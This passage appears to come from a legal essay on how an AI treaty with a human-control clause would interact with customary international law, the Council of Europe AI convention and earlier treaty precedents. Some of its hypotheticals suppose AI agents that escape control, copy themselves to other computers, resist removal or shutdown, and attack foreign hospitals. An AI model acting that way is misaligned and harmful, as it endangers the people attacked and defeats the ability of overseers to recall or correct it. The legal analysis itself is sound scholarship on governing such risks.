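The doubtful cases depend on what "control" means, and reasonable governments could disagree about that. China might argue that an American company had made a powerful model impossible to recall by publishing its weights. The United States could reply that developers in both countries were already publishing weights when the clause was negotiated, and that the parties would have mentioned the practice if they had meant to ban it. This reply is persuasive for models that have caused no serious harm. It would not help much if government testers had reported before release that a particular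 model could copy itself to other computers and resist removal.

The officer with a few seconds to cancel is a harder case, because the clause does not specify whether a person must understand a decision as well as be able to stop it. If the officer approved hundreds of targets a day and never rejected one, that record would be good evidence that the machine was making the decisions. A state that had studied how long officers need, and designed the system accordingly, would have a much stronger defence.

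Even in the clearest cases, the complaining state has to prove what happened. The clause requires no reports or inspections, so China might never learn that the American government knew about the escaped agent. The clause's vagueness also makes the remedy uncertain. A court could order a party to adopt appropriate measures, but it would be reluctant to write the safety regulations itself.

### Whether the clause sharpens the customary duty or repeats it

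One view is that the clause supplements custom by making due diligence more specific. It identifies one kind of harm that its parties have foreseen, so a government that ratified it could hardly claim later that nobody had thought AI might escape control. The ICJ also said in 2025 that treaties and custom "inform each other", which would let a court use the clause when deciding what reasonable care involves.

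This is correct but incomplete, because the clause clarifies the aim of the duty much more than the standard governments must meet. It identifies human control as a concern for governments but does not specify how often to test AI systems or who should have the power to shut them down.

The opposite view is that the clause adds nothing, because "appropriate measures" is close to a definition of due diligence, and a state that already had to act reasonably takes on no new duty by promising to do so. On this view the clause is a statement of purpose, like the friendship article in *Oil Platforms*.

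For a state that accepts a broad customary duty, the clause would overlap with that duty a great deal, but not entirely. The customary duty protects other states, so China could invoke it only if the danger reached Chinese interests or those of the international community. Under the clause, China could complain that the United States had taken no measures at all, even if the only hospitals at risk were American. The clause would also settle a disputed point between the parties. The United States has denied that state practice establishes a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. If it ratified the clause, it could no longer use that argument to deny that it owed China any measures to keep AI agents under control.

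A treaty clause may also allow a state to bring a claim before a court. If the treaty let either party bring disputes about its interpretation to the ICJ, the Court could hear a claim under the clause but might not have jurisdiction over the same claim under customary international law.

### Whether the clause lowers the standard

A more worrying claim is that a weak treaty gives governments an excuse. They can say that a modest programme meets the treaty, and argue that customary law cannot require more than the parties considered appropriate. They can also cite the ICJ, which in 2025 inferred compliance with customary law from compliance with the climate treaties.

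That inference is a poor basis for the argument. The Court limited it to the present stage and to the climate treaties "as interpreted by the Court", that is, after it had read demanding obligations into them. The human-control clause also does not exempt states from the customary duty to prevent harm.

The argument is also circular. Whether a government complied with the clause depends on what "appropriate" means, and a court would probably look to custom to decide that. Measures that fall short of due diligence would then fall short of the clause too.

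How states apply the clause is more likely to lower the standard than its wording is. Suppose thirty governments join the treaty and for ten years accept a short annual letter from each developer as sufficient. A court deciding what care is reasonable might take that practice into account, especially if no party had objected. Negotiators who want to avoid this should be careful about which measures they describe as adequate in later decisions.

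### Whether agreeing to a weak text is itself a breach

Some critics might argue that governments break the law by agreeing to so little. If states must protect life against foreseeable threats, two governments that understand the danger and agree on one empty sentence have arguably failed in that duty. The duty to cooperate strengthens the argument. On climate change, the ICJ held in 2025 that customary law requires states to continuously develop, maintain and implement a collective policy. Critics could also cite *Al-Saadoon*, in which the European Court of Human Rights objected to agreements that conflict with the European Convention.

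The human-control clause does not conflict with a party's other duties. A party can comply with both by testing models, licensing developers or banning dangerous systems. The duty to cooperate on climate change rests on a recognised common interest and a shared temperature goal, and no court has applied it to AI in the same form. A duty to negotiate does not normally include a duty to reach agreement, as the Permanent Court held in a dispute between Lithuania and Poland in 1931. It would be odd if governments could lawfully end talks without a treaty but broke the law by concluding a modest one.

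A government's responsibility depends on what it does or fails to do apart from signing. Suppose the United States and China sign the clause in March. In June the American government learns that an AI agent is attacking hospitals in Shanghai, and it waits. Its breach begins in June, when it could have acted, and it would have breached customary international law even without the clause. Or suppose that in April the United States repeals a law requiring shutdown tests because it considers the clause sufficient. The repeal might breach its duty of due diligence if the tests were a reasonable protection that nothing replaced. Signing in March was lawful in both cases, though China could cite the signature as evidence that the United States knew of the danger.

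If the two governments promised to conceal escaped AI agents from the countries those agents were attacking, each act of concealment could breach the customary duty to warn. A treaty that merely requires too little does not cause such a breach, because it does not require either government to do anything unlawful.

### When repeated commitments become evidence of custom

Leaders already talk regularly about keeping AI development under human control. According to The Tribune, Xi said in September that China and the United States have the capability and responsibility to do this, and he called for the same in November. If such statements continue for years, someone will argue that they have become customary law.

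Repeating AI safety commitments does not by itself create customary law, because custom also needs general practice. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, a resolution of an international organisation or conference cannot create a rule by itself, but it can be evidence of what states believe the law requires. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a long series of General Assembly resolutions calling the use of such weapons illegal fell short of proving a rule, because many states had voted against them or abstained.

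The content of the statements must also be able to work as a rule. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty rule on dividing the seabed had become custom and so bound West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. The ICJ rejected this for several reasons, including continuing doubt about what the rule's exception for "special circumstances" meant. It also required extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states whose interests were specially affected. For advanced AI, those states would surely include the United States and China.

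The Delhi declaration is weak evidence on all these points. The governments called its initiatives voluntary, which is nearly the opposite of saying that the law requires them, and did not mention human control. Xi's statements come closer to stating a rule, but a "responsibility" may be moral or political rather than legal. The American president has been much less consistent.

Governments should still not assume that a soft text will have no legal effect. In 2022 the General Assembly recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, with 161 votes in favour. Burri thinks many of those states may have trusted that their votes would not create a binding right. Of the participants in the ICJ's climate case, 47 per cent argued that the right was legally binding and 24 per cent that it was not. By his count, only 30 of the participating states both had the right in their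 national law and accepted it as binding internationally. The Court nevertheless cited the resolution, along with regional treaties and the laws of more than a hundred countries, as evidence that states had accepted the right.

The Court had national laws to cite in that case, and a future claim about AI would need them too. Suppose that by 2035 eighty countries, including the United States and China, had banned the operation of advanced AI systems that nobody can shut down. If their governments also said that international law required the ban, and protested when another state allowed such a system, the earlier declarations would help show how the rule had formed. The rule would probably be narrower than the slogan, perhaps a duty not to knowingly permit such systems.

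## Clauses that settle the relation in advance

Much of the uncertainty about how an AI treaty would fit with older law arises if the treaty doesn't address the question. Negotiators can reduce it by including a relationship clause, which states how the treaty relates to other rules. Under Article 30(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, or that it is not to be considered incompatible with that treaty, the other treaty prevails. A court then doesn't have to decide which treaty is newer or more specific.

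### The main kinds of clause

The mildest kind of clause leaves other law in place. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage makes the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable to accident victims and lets governments cap that liability. Article XVIII adds that the convention does not affect any rights over nuclear damage that its parties have under general international law. A farmer with contaminated land can sue only the operator, but the farmer's government may still have a claim against the state where the plant stands.

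A priority clause puts one treaty above others. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for instance, prevails between its parties over four conventions from 1958. Article 103 of the UN Charter reaches much further, covering obligations under "any other international agreement", but it does not mention custom. Koskenniemi's 2006 draft for the International Law Commission claims that the Charter prevails over custom as well, but the wording alone does not establish this. Negotiators who want an AI treaty to override custom should therefore mention custom in the priority clause.

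Other clauses give existing treaties priority over the new one. Under Article 104 of the North American Free Trade Agreement, listed environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, prevailed over the trade rules where the two conflicted. A government that could meet its environmental duty in several ways had to choose the one that conflicted least with the trade rules.

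A minimum clause allows other law to set a higher standard. Article 41 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, leaves in place any national or international rule that does more to realise children's rights. Such a clause works well as long as people agree on which rule does more.

Few treaties exclude liability between states. The partners in the International Space Station did so in their 1998 agreement, waiving claims against one another for damage arising from the station's operations. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, or claims by injured people and the families of those killed.

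Negotiators can combine these types of clause. Under Article 22 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, states keep their rights and duties under existing agreements unless exercising them would seriously damage or threaten biological diversity. A similar clause in an AI treaty could leave trade agreements unchanged except where they required the sale of chips to a dangerous project.

Koskenniemi's draft also advises on how to write such clauses, although the Commission's study group had not yet discussed that part. It says the clauses should be clear, refer to specific provisions and be linked to a way of settling disputes. They must not affect the rights of states outside the treaty, undermine the treaty's purpose, or be so open-ended that the parties' obligations are unclear.

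### The human rights safeguard in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) has several relationship clauses. The most important, Article 21, bars any interpretation of the convention as "limiting, derogating from or otherwise affecting" human rights, or related legal rights and obligations, under a party's own laws or "any other relevant international agreement to which it is party".

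Suppose Iceland ratified the AI convention and then required companies to give a regulator the full record of every conversation with a medical chatbot. Iceland might cite Article 8 of the convention, which requires adequate oversight of AI systems. But Article 21 would prevent Iceland from using that duty to reduce its citizens' privacy rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The regulator would still have to show that it needed the records and could not do its work with less information.

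Article 21 does not mention customary international law. A government would have only a weak argument that the parties listed what they wanted to preserve and deliberately left custom out. Custom normally continues to apply when a treaty does not mention it, and Article 4 separately requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights obligations in "applicable international law", which includes custom. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) also explains that no provision is intended to create new human rights or undermine existing protections.

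The omission matters more outside human rights law. A state's customary duty to prevent harm to other states is neither a human right nor obviously a "related" obligation, so Article 21 probably doesn't cover it. If a Canadian AI system damaged a power grid in Norway, Norway would have to argue that the convention left customary law in place by default. That argument would probably succeed, but Norway wouldn't need it if Article 21 also preserved customary duties.

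The negotiating record is unlikely to show why custom is missing. Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a law professor at Lund University, writes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the drafting sessions were confidential and that the public can see four drafts but not the states' positions. The explanatory report helps, but by its own terms it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Stoyanova would treat it as part of the treaty's context or as a supplementary aid to interpretation.

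Stoyanova also finds that the convention does little to make existing rights more concrete. Early drafts included a right to human review and a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, but the negotiators removed both as express rights. Article 21 therefore protects existing human rights law, which often has no specific answer to questions about AI. She expects the convention's principles, such as transparency and reliability, to help courts develop those answers. The words "otherwise affecting" in Article 21 should not prevent this, since the clause is meant to stop governments from using the convention to weaken rights.

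### Wider protection

Article 22 makes the convention a minimum standard by letting parties grant "a wider measure of protection" than it requires. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, that protection can come from domestic law or from existing or future international agreements. Switzerland, for example, could ratify the convention and still ban live facial recognition, even though the convention only requires it to assess whether certain uses of AI need a ban or moratorium.

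The clause does not require any state to go further, and it offers no defence under other treaties. If a Swiss ban on an imported AI product violated a trade agreement, Switzerland could not rely on Article 22, which governs only how to interpret the AI convention.

It can also be hard to tell which of two laws protects people more. Suppose a government ordered platforms to delete all AI-generated images of politicians. The order would better protect the politicians' reputations but restrict satirists' freedom of expression. Article 22 should not let the government describe the order simply as wider protection. The government would still have to justify the restriction under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights or its regional equivalent, which Article 21 preserves.

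### Earlier agreements and EU law

Article 27(1) lets parties that have already made an agreement on the same matters keep applying it, but only in a way that is "not inconsistent with the object and purpose" of the AI convention. The explanatory report specifically includes trade agreements.

The United States and Japan have both signed the AI convention, which requires adequate transparency and oversight. Their 2019 digital trade agreement generally forbids either government to demand a company's source code or algorithms as a condition of selling software in its market. If both states ratified the convention, they could probably still apply this trade rule to each other, since the trade agreement lets regulators and courts demand code for a specific investigation. Without that exception, Article 27 of the convention would make it much harder to defend a refusal to let any regulator inspect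 an AI system that decides who gets welfare payments.

Article 27(1) covers only agreements that states have "already concluded". If the two countries made a stricter agreement on trade secrets after joining the convention, the general rules on later treaties would apply. The test in Article 27 is also broad, because the convention's purpose is full consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Almost any dispute about AI could involve one of these, so the clause is close to the open-ended wording that Koskenniemi's draft warns against.

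Article 27(2) is a disconnection clause, under which parties that belong to the EU apply EU rules, including court decisions, to one another on matters within the convention's scope. The convention still applies in full between them and other parties. The clause also covers non-EU parties bound by the same rules, which could include Norway through its participation in the EU's internal market.

For now, the clause can apply to few states. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists no EU member state as a signatory. In its declaration, the EU commits to applying the convention's obligations to private actors through its AI Act.

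Like Article 30(4) of the Vienna Convention, this division between pairs of states fits human rights poorly. Suppose Germany joined the AI convention and used a biased system to assess asylum claims. France would have to complain under EU law, while Canada, as a party, could rely on the convention. But Germany runs only one system and cannot give applicants different protections depending on which state might complain, so in practice it would have to meet the stricter standard. If the AI Act fell short of the convention, the disconnection clause would not protect Germany from a complaint by Canada.

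The convention has no court to decide such questions. Under Article 29, parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including the Conference of the Parties, a body made up of the member governments. The Conference can recommend how to interpret a provision. Its recommendations are not binding, but the parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference will not exist until the convention is in force. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh therefore calls the convention "expressive hard law", a treaty in form that so far mainly signals support.

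### The national security exception

Article 3(2) of the convention exempts national security activities "with the understanding" that they are consistent with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. This wording is broader than Article 21 because it covers customary international law as well as agreements.

The exception also has limits. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers a dual-use system when a government uses it for purposes other than national security. The usual tests of legality, necessity and proportionality still apply as far as the state's human rights treaties require them.

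Suppose a British intelligence agency used AI to search the private messages of every machine-learning researcher in the country. If the search violated the right to privacy, the United Kingdom would be in breach of its human rights treaties. It might also be in breach of the AI convention, depending on how one reads the "understanding". If the understanding is a condition, an unlawful programme loses the exemption and must meet the convention's requirements on matters such as oversight and remedies. If it is only a reminder that other law still applies, the United Kingdom would have breached only the human rights treaties.

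The second reading is more likely, because the negotiators could have written "provided that" if they had wanted an unlawful activity to lose the exemption. The wording still prevents a government from presenting the exemption as permission to spy on its citizens.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence without any such proviso. The explanatory report confirms that this doesn't put military AI beyond the law either. But the report is weaker authority than the treaty, and a future AI agreement could easily include the same assurance in its text for both exceptions.

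### What the island states declared

States that cannot get a preserving clause into a treaty sometimes attach a declaration instead. Fiji, Kiribati, Nauru, Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu did this when they signed or ratified the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in the 1990s. They declared, in similar terms, that joining would "in no way constitute a renunciation" of their rights under the law of state responsibility for the harmful effects of climate change.

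The declarations could not change the treaty, which allows no reservations, and one state's interpretation of a treaty does not bind the others. If the convention had clearly excluded compensation, a declaration by Tuvalu could not have restored it.

These declarations are useful as evidence. It is difficult to infer a shared intention to displace general law when several parties stated on joining that the treaty did not displace it. A small country joining an AI treaty dominated by the United States and China could easily make the same declaration, and would be wise to do so if the text were unclear.

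### Paragraph 51 of the Paris decision

Wealthy countries tried to limit their liability for climate change during the Paris negotiations in 2015. Vulnerable states wanted a separate article on loss and damage, meaning harm from climate change that people cannot avoid or adapt to. The United States and others feared that it would support claims for compensation. The Paris Agreement included the article as Article 8, but paragraph 51 of the conference decision that adopted the Agreement states that Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation.

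Governments adopted that paragraph by consensus together with the Agreement, so a court interpreting Article 8 has good reason to treat the paragraph as part of the context. A state that claimed compensation under Article 8 alone would almost certainly lose.

A conference decision is nevertheless weaker than a treaty article. The decision is not part of the Paris Agreement that states ratified, and delegates at a later conference can adopt a different one without the amendment and ratification that changing the treaty would require. A decision can help settle what an article means, as the later decisions on the 1.5°C goal did before the ICJ, but it is poorly suited to taking away rights that states hold under other law.

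Paragraph 51 of the decision adopting the Paris Agreement states that Article 8, on loss and damage, provides no basis for liability or compensation. When Nauru joined the Agreement, it declared that paragraph 51 did not limit parties' ability to raise those issues in future. In 2025 the ICJ applied the general rules on state responsibility despite the paragraph.

### Article 18 of the nuclear ban treaty

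The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how a relationship clause can cause the dispute it was meant to prevent. Most of its parties also belong to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Article 18 provides that the new treaty does not prejudice its parties' obligations under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty".

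Critics object that the clause is circular because it protects only obligations consistent with the ban, which need no protection from it. They also argue that it implicitly ranks the Non-Proliferation Treaty below the ban. An early draft provided that the ban did not affect rights and obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without requiring them to be consistent with the ban.

Supporters reply that the older treaty does not oblige anyone to possess nuclear weapons, so a state can comply with both. Article 18 also cannot affect the United States, Russia or any other nuclear-armed state, since none has joined the ban. These points resolve most of the practical worry, but the critics are still right about the drafting, because readers have to infer which treaty prevails when the two differ. The clause also doesn't cover rights under existing agreements, or agreements that states make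 later.

The same formula would be worse in an AI treaty. If the treaty banned the publication of certain research, a government could argue that the clause did not protect its duty to respect free expression, because that duty was inconsistent with the ban. An apparent safeguard would then support the claim that the ban overrides the duty. The argument might fail for other reasons, including the rights of states outside the treaty, but human rights lawyers would have to rebut it.

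### The gap in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no relationship clause in the places where one would normally appear. The preamble and Articles I to V, which set out the purpose, definitions, institutions and main limits, don't contain one, and neither do Articles IX to XV, which run from the monitoring of researchers to withdrawal. Article XII refers to self-defence, but that reference concerns the use of force and doesn't settle how the rest of the agreement relates to other law.

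The preamble to the MIRI draft recalls earlier arms control agreements but mentions neither human rights nor general international law. The preambles to the climate treaties, by contrast, helped to persuade the ICJ that the parties had not meant to displace other rules. A court would probably reach the same result for the MIRI draft, since general law normally still applies when a treaty is silent, but it would have less text to rely on.

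Such a clause is most needed where the draft affects non-parties or private data. Article I denies non-parties access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, regardless of what the parties have promised them in trade agreements. Article IV requires a state to report all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP before the run begins. Scher and colleagues recognise that the data may include health records and banking information, and provide for supervised access and safeguards against copying. But they do not specify what happens if a privacy law forbids even supervised access.

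The problem would grow if governments split the proposal into several agreements. Scher and colleagues expect this, pointing to nuclear weapons, where separate treaties created the inspection agency, restricted proliferation and reduced the American and Soviet arsenals. An AI research agreement might classify a training method as secret while a chip agreement required inspectors to share code containing it. Each agreement would need a clause on its relation to the other.

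### Three clauses for an AI treaty

A clause to preserve other law might read: "Nothing in this Agreement limits a Party's obligations under human rights treaties or customary international law, including the law of state responsibility." This wording covers customary law, which Article 21 of the Council of Europe convention omits, and has no condition like the one in the nuclear ban treaty. If inspectors asked for a hospital's patient records because a developer had used them for training, the government would still have to show that the request was compatible with the right to privacy. In the earlier example of an AI agent that attacked hospitals in Shanghai, the United States could not claim that the agreement had replaced its customary duties.

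The clause would preserve only the human rights duties that each party already has, so the parties' obligations would still differ. China, for example, would not become bound by the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The clause also would not protect promises in trade agreements. Its main drawback is that a government could refuse to enforce a research ban by claiming that the ban violated free expression. Some refusals would be justified and others might conceal cheating, so the parties would need an independent body to tell them apart.

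A clause that limits remedies should be much narrower: "If a Party reports a training run late, the other Parties may respond only with the export restrictions in Annex B, unless the delay was deliberate or contributed to damage abroad." A court that followed *ELSI* should find this clear enough to exclude ordinary countermeasures. The clause would stop a missed deadline from starting a trade war or justifying suspension of the whole agreement. The late party would still have to submit its report, because the clause restricts only how others respond.

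This clause would not bind non-parties or the Security Council. Parties could also still disagree about intent. If the United States blamed the delay on a clerical error and China called it deliberate, somebody would have to examine the evidence before either could know which responses were lawful. Without a fact-finding procedure, China could treat its own accusation as proof and retaliate as if the clause did not exist.

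The strongest clause would exclude compensation: "No Party owes another Party compensation, under this Agreement or general international law, for damage caused by a model whose training the technical body approved." Unlike paragraph 51, this would be a treaty article and refer expressly to general international law. It would probably defeat one party's claim against another for an accident caused by an approved model.

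Such a clause would not make the conduct lawful. A state that had breached its duties would still have to end the breach and might owe an apology. Victims could still sue the developer where national law allowed it, and states would still have a duty under human rights treaties to provide remedies. A non-party could still claim compensation, and the clause could not authorise a violation of a peremptory norm.

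The exclusion is also too generous as written, because it would apply even if a government learned after the approval that the model was attacking foreign hospitals and chose to do nothing. Negotiators could borrow the exception for wilful misconduct from the space station agreement and extend it to known dangers that a government ignores. States with few AI developers would still gain little from the bargain, since they would give up claims they are far more likely to bring than to face. In return, they could reasonably ask for a compensation fund paid for by the countries where developers train the models.
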